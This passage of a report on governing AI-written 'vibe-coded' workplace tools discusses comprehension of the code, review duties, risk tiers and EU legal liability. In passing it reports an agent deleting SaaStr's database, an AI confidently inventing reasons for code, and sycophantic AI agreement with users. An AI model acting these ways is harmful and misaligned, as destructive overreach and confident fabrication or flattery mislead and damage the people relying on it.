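The benefit may be smaller at work. The group that had to explain spent longer with the code, and Sankaranarayanan concedes that slowing people down may have helped in itself. Participants also repaired the code right after building it, so the experiment does not show what they would remember six months later. The comparison with hand coding is uneven because the hand coders had met only 42 percent of the requirements when time ran out, and a fault may be easier to find in a smaller program.

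Some participants tried to get past the requirement without understanding the code. On average they needed 2.4 attempts for each piece of code, and 62 percent of the rejected answers just repeated the request or the names in the code. It is unclear how Sankaranarayanan arrived at the 62 percent figure, since the software recorded only the length of each answer. At work, an author could also have another AI write the explanation.

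The finance officer probably could not pass the test honestly. The officer could describe what happens on the screen, but a sample answer of that kind, that clicking a button adds the course to the list, earned the lowest score. A passing answer explained that the application waits for the database to confirm before it updates the list. The experiment therefore supports a requirement for people who know some programming, but provides little evidence about people who know none.

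A company could instead ask the officer to explain how the software should behave. Before each change, the officer might have to write down who should be able to see a new kind of record, what should happen if saving fails, and which existing rules the change must not affect. The answers would show whether the officer had thought about these questions and give a reviewer something to compare with the code, but writing them would not help the officer understand the code. Nobody seems to have tested such a requirement.

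### Written reasons and AI explanations

The officer's answers would also be a record of intent. Many practitioners in Tavantzis's review recommend writing down what a change is for, why the author chose that approach and any known exceptions. Someone who cannot read code can do much of this as well as a developer can. A note such as "Claims close on the 25th because payroll runs on the 27th" takes ten seconds to write and could save a successor from a serious mistake. If the company keeps the officer's requests to the agent, it already has a partial record.

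Coding agents need these reasons too. One of Lyu's interviewees pointed out that a person can ask a colleague why they wrote something a certain way, but a model cannot. In the survey, 83.8 percent of respondents thought it effective to put recurring project knowledge into written guides that an agent can use, the highest rating of any practice. These ratings are still opinions, and Tavantzis and colleagues call for research into whether written reasons help people or agents understand and change AI-written software.

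Written records cannot replace understanding the code. Osmani argues that a specification always leaves many small decisions open, and that one detailed enough to settle them all would be more or less the program itself. Naur's compiler team had good documentation and still went wrong. The successor can learn from a record that only finance should see bank details, but not whether the code enforces this.

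An AI can also explain the code to the successor, who may learn a lot from it. Experiments give mixed evidence on whether such explanations help people who can program. In Sankaranarayanan's group with unrestricted AI, the six people who repaired the fault had asked the AI for explanations 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed. In Balepur's study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code answered 64 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 65 percent for students who had only copied the task into the chat. Each result depends on a group of only six people, so neither settles the question.

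An AI can read the code to answer questions about what it does, but may have no record of why it was written that way. If the successor asks why claims close on the 25th, an agent without that record can only suggest a plausible reason. One practitioner in Tavantzis's review warns that an AI may invent a reason and state it confidently, which is worse than admitting that it does not know. The successor should ask the agent to point to the request or document that gives the reason, and treat the answer as a guess if the agent cannot do so.

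### If AI can maintain the code

All of this assumes that people will have to understand the code. One of Lyu's interviewees disagrees and compares AI with compilers. When compilers were new, some programmers distrusted them and checked the machine code they produced. Almost nobody does this now, and the interviewee expects the same to happen with AI-written code.

Comprehension debt, as Tavantzis and colleagues define it, also shrinks when people need to understand less. A good AI maintainer can read the whole expense tool in minutes, find all three copies of a rule and change them together. Yang's test showed that AI reviewers have already improved quickly. For a tool that renames copies of receipt photos, the officer may already not need to understand the code at all.

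The same interviewee goes further and suggests not maintaining the code at all. The company would keep the specification, the tests and whatever else was needed to build the tool, and have an AI rewrite it from scratch when something had to change. Lyu and colleagues call this "regenerative software", and 67.1 percent of their survey respondents thought it effective. It would remove the clutter left by repairs. But the company would have to transfer two years of claims to the new version, and would lose any rule that existed only in the old code. Every earlier test and signature would also apply to code the company no longer used.

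One weakness in the comparison with compilers is that a compiler does not have to decide what the programmer wanted, because a programming language has exact rules. A request in plain English leaves gaps that an agent has to fill. Two agents could both follow the request to send large claims to the head of finance and still treat a claim of exactly €500 differently. The more capable agent may choose better, or ask, but somebody at the company has to know the right answer.

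Relying on AI for maintenance also makes the company dependent on a supplier. Lyu and colleagues found that a supplier's model update could make a team's agent better or worse even though the team had changed nothing. Such an update wouldn't change the expense tool's code, but the agent might handle the next repair request differently. Better models reduce this risk on average, but the company would still need a way to notice a bad repair.

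Better AI maintainers could therefore remove much of the need for people to understand code, but someone would still have to know what the tool should do: who may see which claims, which exceptions are deliberate, what a wrong result looks like and when to switch the tool off. The officer is well placed to know these things and may be the only person who does. If the officer leaves without writing them down, even the best available agent cannot tell the successor whether the company wants department heads to see each other's claims, though it could make the tool work either way.

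## Review duties for organizations

The finance officer sent 40 colleagues a link to the expense tool without asking anyone, because no company rule required it. Companies had the same problem earlier with spreadsheets, and many responded with *end-user computing controls*, which are rules for spreadsheets and other tools built outside the IT department.

### What companies did about spreadsheets

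In the United States, much of the pressure came from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a series of accounting scandals. The act made public companies answerable for the controls behind their financial reports, including those over spreadsheets. *Controls over Spreadsheets for Financial Reporting in Practice* (Coster, Leon and colleagues, 2011) reports that 77 companies had to disclose a serious weakness in their spreadsheet controls between 2004 and mid-2008. One of them, the furniture retailer Design Within Reach, lacked controls to stop people from changing data and formulas without permission.

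In 2004 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers proposed a method for controlling the spreadsheets behind a company's financial reports. The company lists the spreadsheets, ranks them by how likely and how serious a misstatement would be, decides which controls the important ones need, and adds any that are missing. Possible controls include inspecting the formulas and *change control*, which means recording and checking every change. Another is *separation of duties*, which means that the person who builds or uses a spreadsheet is not the one who checks it. This separation matters because people can falsify their own spreadsheets, as John Rusnak, a trader at the American bank Allfirst, did to misstate his trading position.

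*A Practical Approach to Managing Spreadsheet Risk in a Global Business* (Lemon and Ferguson, 2010) gives the fullest account of such a program. Executives at a global energy company ordered a fix after several spreadsheet errors over a few years. The program required owners to register their important spreadsheets and databases. Someone independent had to validate each one before its first use and periodically after that. Every change to a file's structure or function needed a written reason and an independent review.

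The project team then brought about 900 of the most critical spreadsheets up to standard. They compared each one with the rules, corrected it, had someone else check that nothing had broken, and explained the owner's continuing duties to them. This took three to five days per spreadsheet, or 2,700 to 4,500 days in all, which is 12 to 20 years of work for one person at 220 working days a year. Thousands of less important spreadsheets were also in use.

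Two of the controls were hard to maintain. People created and retired spreadsheets almost daily, so the inventory kept going out of date until the company let owners register files online and line managers see the entries for their own areas. The change logs relied on users to record their changes, and Lemon and Ferguson warn that such manual systems tend to break down. For the most critical files, the company bought software that detects certain kinds of change and prompts a reviewer to sign off on them.

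Lemon and Ferguson, who work for the consulting firm that advised the company, consider the approach sound. They give no error counts from before or after, so it is unclear whether the spreadsheets became more accurate.

### Rules on paper and rules in use

Many companies had rules for tools that users built, but few people fully followed them. *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* (Rittweger and Langan, 2010) cites a 1992 survey of 107 executives in charge of information systems. Most had rules or guidelines restricting what users could develop, but reported full compliance only 27 percent of the time. About half had rules or guidelines for auditing a tool after someone had built it, which is the nearest equivalent to reviewing the expense tool. Compliance with these was lowest. The executives reported full compliance 10 percent of the time and said that people ignored the guidance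 completely 41 percent of the time. These figures cover only the tools the executives knew about.

Coster and colleagues surveyed 38 American public companies that were working to comply with Sarbanes-Oxley. The table lists some of the controls used by the 26 companies that answered the longer version of the survey.

| Control | Companies using it |
|---|---|
| Folders with limited access | 77% |
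| Formal review process | 58% |
| More than one person responsible for data and maintenance | 46% |
| Independent review group | 23% |
| Compulsory tracking of changes in Excel | 19% |
| Policy with design standards | 12% |
| Compulsory training for developers | 8% |

The most common control is one that an IT department can set up once. Most controls that need continuing effort from other people are less common. Formal review is an exception, but seven of 23 respondents said their reviewers had little or no experience with the subject matter.

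Of the 24 companies that answered the question, 11 said internal reviews had found lapses in their spreadsheet controls, and five said reviews had found financial statement errors that came from spreadsheets. The sample is small, and most respondents were internal auditors, who may hear of more lapses than others do. But these companies risked public disclosure if their controls failed, so they had more reason to be strict than a company has with an expense tool.

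Companies that wanted good rules also had little evidence to help choose them. Kulesz (2011) found in *From Good Practices to Effective Policies for Preventing Errors in Spreadsheets* that experienced practitioners contradicted one another and that nobody had published rules with a scientific basis.

### Citizen developers on low-code platforms

A *low-code platform* lets people build applications from ready-made parts with little or no programming. These applications can connect to other systems and serve whole departments, so they are more like the expense tool than most spreadsheets are.

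*Towards a Governance of Low-Code Development Platforms* (Heuer, Kurtz and Böhmann, 2022) describes a multinational consumer goods company that had opened Microsoft's low-code platform to all its staff without any rules. About 1 percent of employees, 258 people, used it, but it held 944 applications and 24,018 "flows", or automated sequences of tasks. Of the flows, 695 used connectors that could link internal data to outside services. All the applications and flows were in one shared space that nobody monitored.

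The company and the researchers then designed a set of rules. Each department got its own space and named two owners responsible for it. The owners met regularly as a board. The IT department blocked risky connectors and began to monitor new ones. Department heads kept control of the applications their business depended on, while IT made the technical decisions. When staff commented on the design, compliance asked for fewer restrictions and cyber security asked for more monitoring. Heuer and colleagues judged the result by such feedback, not by whether fewer things went wrong.

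Interviews at other companies point to similar measures. *Governing Citizen Development to Address Low-Code Platform Challenges* (Viljoen, Radić and colleagues, 2024) draws on 30 interviews and emphasizes technical experts and the platform's own safeguards. *Navigating Flexibility and Standardisation in Low-Code/No-Code Development* (Viljoen, Stelzl and colleagues, 2025) draws on 57 interviews at two multinational technology companies. Both companies let citizen developers experiment in a *sandbox*, a separate copy where mistakes cannot affect live data. One company then moves each change through development, test and pre-production copies before it goes live. The 2025 study recommends stricter rules for critical processes than for routine tasks, and extra review where a platform lacks its own safeguards.

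One of these companies has a support center with more than 250 people, which few employers could afford. *Making Citizen Development Work Across Low-Code Maturity Levels* (Alguera Kleine, Lorenz and Clauß, 2026) describes a smaller arrangement in which "low-code champions" link the IT department with the rest of the business. A champion could have told the finance officer to ask who may see which claim.

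Viljoen and colleagues warn that excessive control can demotivate citizen developers, who are often volunteers. *Exploring The Role Of Autonomy and Psychological Ownership Of Citizen Developers* (Alguera Kleine and Elshan, 2026) found that rules meant to help these employees can easily feel like policing. Employees who feel policed may stop building tools or stop telling anyone about them.

Low-code experience applies only partly to vibe coding, because a coding agent writes new code each time instead of using ready-made parts that the supplier wrote and thousands of customers may share. Both companies tell their developers to prefer the platform's standard features to custom ones, and that practice does carry over. An officer who uses a platform's built-in company login, instead of having the agent write one, leaves less new code to review.

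### Current guidance on vibe coding

The most relevant official advice, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (26 October 2026), recommends that organizations require more review, testing and approval as risk rises. A prototype or an internal tool without sensitive data is low risk. Tools that handle logins, secrets or personal information, or that support critical infrastructure, carry more risk.

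The guidance also warns about *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to agree with the user. People should not treat that agreement as proof that code is correct or secure, and should ask neutral questions, such as "Who can open this claim?"

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells users that "you remain responsible for directing the work and validating the results." It also says that secure, reliable code still requires technical expertise. The officer therefore has a duty that they cannot carry out alone, so the employer has to supply the expertise.

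Two other publications take different approaches. ISACA's *Is Vibe Coding Ready for Prime Time*, from a professional association for IT auditors, sorts tools by type. Cloudflare's *Enterprise AI Vibe Coding Platform*, from a company that sells internet infrastructure, describes a platform on which all employees could build tools under central controls. The expense tool shows how much the approach matters:

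| Publication | What determines the controls | Result for the expense tool |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | The data and the purpose | More review, because the tool holds personal information |
| ISACA | The type of tool | Light review as an "internal tool", or compulsory human review as "business logic" |
| Cloudflare | The platform | Controls on identity and data, and a log of what happens |

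ISACA's categories overlap, so the officer could choose the lighter one in good faith. ISACA advises against using real customer data in low-risk tools, but the expense tool holds employee data. Cloudflare's identity controls could keep strangers out, but would not stop Ana, who has a valid login, from opening Ben's claim. The Canadian approach rightly focuses here on the harm the tool could do.

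All three publications give advice or designs, but none documents what happened when an organization adopted them, so the case for any particular duty has to come from other sources.

### Eleven possible duties

*Registration* puts each tool on a list with its purpose, its owner and the data it holds. Without such a list, a company that learns of a flaw like the one in Lovable's databases cannot tell which of its tools have it. The consumer goods company learned about its 695 risky flows only by counting them. Registering a tool takes its author a few minutes, and keeping the list current takes further work. Registration becomes a formality when people never update their entries, so the publishing platform should create and update them wherever it can.

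Each tool also needs a named owner, who decides on changes and answers questions about it. Two owners are safer, because one may leave. The job takes little time until something goes wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how much having a named owner helps. Naming an owner does no good if that person has left the company or is a manager who has never opened the tool. The company could catch both problems by asking owners once a year to log in and show how they would switch the tool off.

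*Limits on data and permissions* reduce the harm from faults that nobody finds. The expense tool cannot leak account numbers that it does not hold, and SaaStr's agent could not have deleted the database without access to it. This makes the case for limits unusually strong, even without studies that measure their effect. Limits are less convenient, though, because finance would have to look up account numbers in the payroll system. Weak limits are mostly symbolic. The energy company knew that people could crack the passwords on its files fairly easily, but it required them mainly to signal that only authorized staff should open the files.

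Planned tests catch wrong totals, bad dates and some gaps in access control. The teacher in Bucharest and her co-author found many faults this way, but they spent far longer testing the application than the AI spent building it. Busy people may tick off tests they have not run. That is harder to do if they must record the input, the expected result and the actual result in a log.

*Automated scanning* catches standard faults, such as passwords in the code, and is inexpensive, though sorting out false alarms takes time. It protects users only if a serious finding stops the release, and a company may release the tool despite a bad result or take a clean one as proof of safety. SC Media UK's *Vibe Coding Risks Are Real* reports a survey by the security company Checkmarx in which 75 percent of firms admitted that they frequently or sometimes deployed code they knew was vulnerable. Checkmarx has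 a commercial interest in such findings, and some of the faults may have been minor.

*Expert review* is the duty most likely to catch a missing permission check on a request that no button on the page sends. It is also the most expensive duty, and a single reviewer still misses many errors. A busy reviewer may only skim the code, so the company should ask reviewers to record which files they read and what they looked for.

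*Approval* ensures that someone decides whether colleagues may use the tool. It takes the approvers' time and delays the release, and there is little evidence that it reduces harm by itself. It becomes a formality when the person who signs cannot judge the tool, which is a reason to have each claim about the tool approved by someone who can judge that claim.

*Monitoring* covers what happens after release. Only 26 percent of the companies in the Sarbanes-Oxley survey had a documented procedure for tracking changes to spreadsheets. The consumer goods company and the energy company both added automatic monitoring. Monitoring mainly requires attention, because a log offers no protection unless someone reads it. A few alerts that require a response are more useful than a complete record. For example, the officer's manager might get an alert when an employee has opened 30 other people's claims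 in an hour.

An *expiry date* ends the approval after a fixed period unless the owner renews it. This removes tools that people have stopped using and keeps an old approval from covering new code indefinitely. The energy company's periodic revalidation is similar, but expiry dates seem untested. The owner needs a warning well in advance, because the expense tool could otherwise stop the day before a payroll run. Owners will renew without thinking if it takes one click, so the company could require them to repeat the planned tests first.

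In a *handover*, the owner passes on what they know before they leave, which might take half a day. Ideally, the successor requests a small change, runs the tests and explains the known exceptions while the owner is still there to correct mistakes. Usually, though, the handover is just a document that the successor first opens when something breaks.

*Shutdown* means being able to stop a faulty tool quickly and to retire an old one without leaving its data online. The company has to keep another way of doing the work, such as accepting claims by e-mail. An untested shutdown plan may fail when it is needed, so the owner should try it on a quiet day.

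### Three tools in three tiers

Eleven duties would be absurd for a tool that draws one person's charts. Companies can avoid this with *risk tiers*, classes of tools that share the same review duties because their failure would do similar harm. An author can place a tool by answering four questions, none of which requires reading code:

1. Does anyone else rely on it?
2. Does it hold confidential information or information about other people?
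3. Can it move money, or change or delete records in another system?
4. Can customers or other outsiders use it?

If every answer is no, the tool belongs in tier 1. A yes to the first or second question puts it in tier 2, and a yes to the third or fourth puts it in tier 3. A company might also put every tool that handles medical records in tier 3.

Suppose the officer has also made a private chart maker that reads a copy of the department's printing costs. It belongs in tier 1. Colleagues rely on the expense tool and it holds their data, but it only records payments that finance makes elsewhere, so it belongs in tier 2. Tier 3 would include a tool that a customer service manager has built to look up an order, work out the refund and instruct a payment company to send it.

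| Duty | Chart maker (tier 1) | Expense tool (tier 2) | Refund tool (tier 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Automatic entry | Full entry | Full entry |
| Named owner | The officer | The officer and a deputy | The manager, a deputy and an engineer |
| Limits | Copies of data only | Company login, no account numbers | Maximum per refund and per day |
| Planned tests | One chart checked by hand | Full list, repeated after changes | Full list, run by someone other than the maker |
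| Automated scanning | If the platform includes it | Every version | Every version |
| Expert review | None | Code that controls access | All code that can affect a payment or access |
| Approval | None | Signed claims, one person for the whole | The same, and security can refuse |
| Monitoring | None | Alerts for unusual access | Daily comparison with orders and payments |
| Expiry | One year | One year | Six months |
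| Handover | None | Reasons, exceptions and tests | The same, plus a briefing for a second engineer |
| Shutdown | Delete it | Return to e-mail, export and delete the data | Rehearsed switch to manual refunds |

This scheme is a judgment based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested it. A company could reasonably choose other dates or set different boundaries.

The refund tool shows why the highest tier needs limits and monitoring as well as review. Suppose it sends 500 refunds a day, averaging €40, and a fault pays one in a hundred twice. The company loses €200 a day. Comparing refunds with orders every day keeps the loss to around €200, but it can reach €6,000 if the company compares them only every 30 days. Nobody may notice the fault between checks because customers rarely report overpayments.

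An attacker who could send commands to the server could do far more damage. The normal daily total is €20,000, so the company might set a daily maximum of €25,000. The payment company should enforce this limit, because a limit in the tool's own code could also be faulty.

### When a tool moves up a tier

A tool can move to a higher tier without anyone thinking of it as a new tool. In the third month, the head of finance asks for the officer's chart of printing costs in every monthly report. The tool moves to tier 2 because someone else now relies on it. Later the officer adds a button that sends corrected figures back to the accounting system, which may seem to the officer like a small convenience. The tool moves to tier 3 because it can now change records elsewhere.

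Several kinds of change should prompt the owner to answer the four questions again:

- *New data*, such as salaries in a tool that used to hold printing costs.
- *New users*, especially people in another department or outside the company.
- *New powers*, such as paying a claim instead of marking it as paid.
- *New connections* to an outside service or another company system.
- *New dependence*, as when finance stops accepting claims by e-mail and the tool becomes the only way to get repaid.

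A change can also call for new checks without moving the tool to another tier. If the expense tool starts to store passport numbers, it stays in tier 2, but nobody who signed for version 14 has considered that risk. The number of users is a weaker signal, since going from 40 colleagues to 60 changes less than adding one outside accountant.

A coding agent can add an outside service in response to a one-sentence request, so the owner may not notice that a change matters. Where possible, the platform should report new connections, new kinds of data and users from new departments. The energy company's monitoring software similarly alerted a reviewer to certain types of changes in spreadsheets.

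Tools can also move to a lower tier. The refund tool moves to tier 2 if the customer service manager disconnects it from the payment company, so that it only suggests an amount for an employee to check and pay. Refunds are then somewhat slower, but the manager has far fewer duties.

### Bans, approved platforms and review of everything

Some companies may prefer to ban vibe coding. A ban is easy to state, and a company where nobody can read code cannot carry out the tier 3 duties. But TechTarget considers a ban likely to be impractical and recommends mapping what people already use. An officer can make an expense tool with only a browser, and staff at large companies have often found Lovable by themselves. An officer who has broken a ban also has a good reason not to ask an engineer to look at the tool, so a ban can leave the company with tools that nobody registers, tests or reviews.

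There seems to be no count of how many employees keep building tools after a ban, so the size of this effect is unknown. It probably depends on what the tool needs. The chart maker can run unnoticed on a laptop, but the refund tool cannot send money without credentials for the payment company, and the employer can refuse to issue them. A ban is therefore easier to enforce on some of the tools that could do the most harm than on tools that matter little.

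A second policy is to let employees build what they like on an approved platform with built-in limits. Official opinion seems to lean toward this policy. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged the industry in 2026 to develop safeguards for vibe coding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Leaders Can Safeguard Against Vibe Coding Security Risks*. A platform can require a company login, keep live data separate and register each tool when its author publishes it, all without relying on the author's memory or skill.

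Approving a platform is not enough, though. The consumer goods company's 24,018 flows were all on a platform it provided. A weakness in the platform can also affect every tool on it, as happened with Lovable. An overly restrictive platform has some of the drawbacks of a ban. If the approved route takes three weeks and Lovable takes an afternoon, some officers will use Lovable. *Balancing Risks and Opportunities in the Governance of Low Code Development Platforms* (Stegmann, Berendorf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with international companies, reaches the preliminary conclusion that strict central control does not always suit them.

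The most cautious of the permissive policies is to have an expert review every tool. Nobody has to sort the tools first, and an author who underestimates a risk cannot avoid review. A small firm with three tools might manage this. At the consumer goods company, spending an hour reviewing each application and flow would have taken almost 25,000 hours, or about 15 years of one person's work, and many of the flows were probably too trivial to need an hour.

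Suppose a company has 200 vibe-coded tools of typical size, with 160 in tier 1, 35 in tier 2 and five in tier 3. Inspecting every tool in full, at 83 hours each, would take 16,600 hours, or about a year's work for ten people. If experts instead spend ten hours on the access code of each tier 2 tool and fully inspect only the tier 3 tools, they need 765 hours, less than half a year's work for one person. Most of the saving comes from not reading tier 1 tools like the chart maker. These numbers are invented and leave out later changes to the tools. AI reviewers could reduce the hours further, though they miss some of the same faults that people do.

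A company can combine the three policies by providing an approved platform for all tools, reserving expert review for those that could harm other people, and forbidding a short list of uses that it can block, such as payments made by a tool whose code no engineer has read.

Any company that adopts such rules now will already have unregistered tools, and their makers will register them only if they do not expect to be punished. A month in which employees can report existing tools without penalty would take little effort. The officer could then report the expense tool, which is at version 23 and which no one has reviewed since version 14. Finding an engineer to read the new code might take weeks, but the company could delete the account numbers the same day.

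## Legal responsibility when the code causes harm

Suppose the finance officer's company is in an EU country. In November, before an engineer has looked at version 23 of the expense tool, a colleague discovers that anyone who logs in can open everyone's claims. According to the server's records, one user has already downloaded the bank details of all 40 people.

No court or regulator seems to have decided yet who must pay when AI-written code causes harm. Lawyers have to work from general rules on negligence, data protection and product liability, which differ between countries.

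### The officer

To win a negligence claim, an injured person usually has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused damage. Courts generally apply an *objective standard*, asking what a reasonable person would have done and making little allowance for the defendant's lack of skill. In the English case Nettleship v Weston (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and injured the friend who was teaching her. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver, even though she was still learning.

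Wells v Cooper (1958) is closer to the officer's position. A householder had fitted a door handle himself, and a visitor fell when it came off in his hand. The court expected the householder to do the job as well as a reasonably competent carpenter, though not a professional working under contract, and found that he had. But it added that some work takes such specialist skill, and is so dangerous if done badly, that a householder should hire an expert. Putting 40 people's bank details online is arguably work of that kind.

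The officer's inability to read code would explain why they missed the fault, but not why they kept changing a tool full of bank details without asking anyone to check the new versions. The objective standard can also help the officer, because a court would compare them with a reasonable finance officer, not a security expert. An officer who had repeated the planned tests and got a clean result from the platform's scanner might have done enough.

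The officer could also argue that hardly anyone reads AI-written code carefully. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, only a quarter of respondents read every line. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues instead that people should manually review and test all code before using it. Neither would settle the matter, because a common practice can itself be careless. In the 1932 T.J. Hooper case, an American court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tugs carried them at the time.

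### The employer

The colleagues are more likely to pursue the company, which can afford to pay. Under the English and American doctrine of *vicarious liability*, an employer is liable for harm that employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

An employer's liability for what its employees do has limits. In 2014 an auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company and not doing its business. The finance officer built the tool to process expense claims, which is the officer's job, so the officer's employer would struggle to make the same argument. The employer may also have been negligent itself, because it let staff publish tools without any check.

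An employer that pays damages can sometimes recover money from the employee responsible. German labor courts limit this according to the degree of fault. An employee normally pays nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence and up to the full amount for gross negligence. A company that had no rules about AI coding tools would find it hard to show that an employee was grossly negligent in using them.

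### Data-protection duties

In the EU, the colleagues' best claim probably comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Most of its duties fall on the *controller*, the person or organization that decides why and how to use personal data. Here that is the company. An employee who handles the data as part of the job is not normally a separate controller. Five of the regulation's articles matter most for the expense tool:

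- Article 25 requires the controller to build data protection into a system's design and its default settings.
- Article 28 requires a contract with any *processor*, meaning an outside firm that handles the data on the controller's behalf, such as the platform that hosts the tool.
- Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including regular testing where appropriate.
- Article 33 gives the controller 72 hours after it learns of a breach to tell the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
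- Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high.

The company may have broken Article 28 before anyone downloaded anything. If the officer signed up to the platform with a private e-mail address, the company may have no contract with the firm that stores its employees' bank details.

Article 32 requires appropriate security rather than perfect security, and a leak alone does not prove that the company violated it. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate. The signed statements from March would help the company do that for version 14, but it has nothing comparable for version 23.

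The 72-hour limit is difficult for a company where nobody understands the code. The company's report must describe what happened, where possible roughly how many people it affects, and what the company is doing about it. The company may send the details in stages, but it still needs an engineer to investigate quickly, and that engineer will be seeing most of the code for the first time.

Under Article 82, the colleagues can claim compensation for financial loss and for non-material damage. According to the Court of Justice, a well-founded fear that someone will misuse the data can count as non-material damage, but each person has to show that they suffered some damage. The company can avoid liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. In a 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, the court held that a controller cannot do this simply by blaming someone who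 worked under its authority.

The authority can also fine the company up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking Article 32. It has to show that the infringement was intentional or negligent, but not that management knew about it, so management's ignorance of the tool would be a poor defense.

### The platform and the AI developer

The platform's liability depends on what went wrong. As a processor, it also has to keep data secure, but it owes damages under the GDPR only if it broke a processor's duties or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. The company would have a good case against the platform if the platform had left its own database open to strangers, but a much weaker one if the coding agent had left out a permission check that nobody requested.

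Platforms generally place responsibility for the finished tool on the customer, as Cursor does in its terms and Lovable did over its database flaw. *The App That Looked Fine and Wasn't* (2026), a summary of a report in The Register, describes a later dispute over an app that Lovable hosted and showcased. Taimur Khan, a tech entrepreneur, found 16 vulnerabilities in the app. Its login code blocked legitimate users and let strangers in, and it exposed 18,697 user records. Lovable says users are responsible for acting on the security recommendations it gives them before they publish. Khan argues that a platform shares the liability if it promotes an app to 100,000 people. That argument would not help the finance officer, because no platform promoted the officer's tool.

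Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 gave business customers ownership of the model's output. They also included an *indemnity*, a promise to cover the cost of claims that the output infringed someone else's intellectual property. OpenAI's business terms that year were similar. Both companies supplied their services "as is", with no warranty that the output was correct. Under these terms, a customer whose AI-written code caused a leak would own the faulty code, and the AI developer would not have promised to pay for the leak.

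Infringement is also a risk. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* describes a lawsuit over copyright and open-source licenses, and notes that users whose AI-written code breaches such a license could arguably be liable themselves. But an indemnity against infringement claims would not help Ben, whose bank details someone has downloaded.

The AI developer may have no contract with the company, since the platform often buys access to the model, and it has none with the colleagues. The colleagues would have to argue that the developer owed them a duty of care or sold a defective product. Courts are only beginning to consider such arguments about AI, and neither of the following cases concerns faulty code. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) cites Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which a Florida federal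 court allowed claims about a chatbot's design to proceed in May 2025. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* (Zeller, 2026) describes a lawsuit, still pending in Chicago in May 2026, over whether an AI provider is responsible for what its product produces.

### Software sold to customers

More rules apply once software leaves the company. Suppose the officer also vibe codes a phone app for storing and sorting family photos and sells it for €3. A fault in the app then deletes a customer's pictures. The table compares how four EU laws apply to the two tools.

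| Law | Expense tool leaks bank details | Photo app deletes a customer's photos |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Applies | Applies if the officer's service stores the photos |
| Product Liability Directive | Does not cover this kind of damage | Covers it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Does not apply, since the tool is not on the market | Applies, but mainly to the app's security |
| AI Act | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |

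The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. The customer has to prove only the defect, the damage and the link between them. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. The directive covers free apps that are part of a commercial activity, but not open-source software from outside any commercial activity.

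An author who cannot read the code gets no special treatment. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What this particular manufacturer knew is irrelevant, so the defense fails if any expert could have found the fault in the photo app. A warning that "AI wrote this app and it may contain errors" would not make a defective app safe, and the officer cannot exclude liability to the customer in the terms of sale. A hacker's exploitation of the fault does not reduce liability either.

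The rules on evidence could be even harder on an author who cannot read the code. If a customer presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and, where proportionate, to present it in an easily understandable form. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. An officer who cannot explain the code would probably have to pay someone else to explain it.

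The directive covers only death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm; damage to property that is not purely for professional use; and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work. The lost photos qualify, unless the customer can get them back at no cost, for example from a backup. Neither a data leak by itself nor a purely financial loss qualifies. Broken access control, which can leak data, was the most common fault in the audit by Deng and colleagues, so much of the harm that vibe-coded applications seem likely to do falls outside the directive.

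It is less clear whether the directive covers tools that a business builds only for itself. Januschewsky (2026), who works in communications in Austria and builds tools with Claude Code, argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that using software internally does not make anyone a manufacturer. But the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, and the directive also covers products that a business uses without selling them. It might therefore cover a vibe-coded program that controls a warehouse lift and injures someone. The question hardly matters for the expense tool, because the directive does not cover the kind of damage the leak caused.

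Other companies may have to pay alongside the officer. The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable, and a component can be an online service that the product needs to work, which could include the platform's database. An AI developer has a better argument against liability for code its model wrote, because the directive's introductory text says that "the mere source code of software" is information and not a product. But if the coding agent itself deleted someone's private files while working, the agent would be the product that did the damage, and its developer would be the manufacturer.

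### Dates and late countries

The directive originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026". The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December", so the directive also covers products placed on the market on 9 December. Older products stay under the old law, but a substantial modification makes a product count as new. Someone who keeps adding features to an old vibe-coded app could bring it under the new rules without noticing.

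EU countries have until 9 December to put the directive into national law, and several look likely to be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), which the law firm Reed Smith published less than four months before the deadline, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. According to Januschewsky, Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, while Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

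If a country is late in adopting the directive into national law, a customer generally cannot use the directive directly against a private company, so the old national law still applies. The new laws will also differ a little between countries. Finland, for instance, does not let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects courts will have to work out when a software fault justifies damages.

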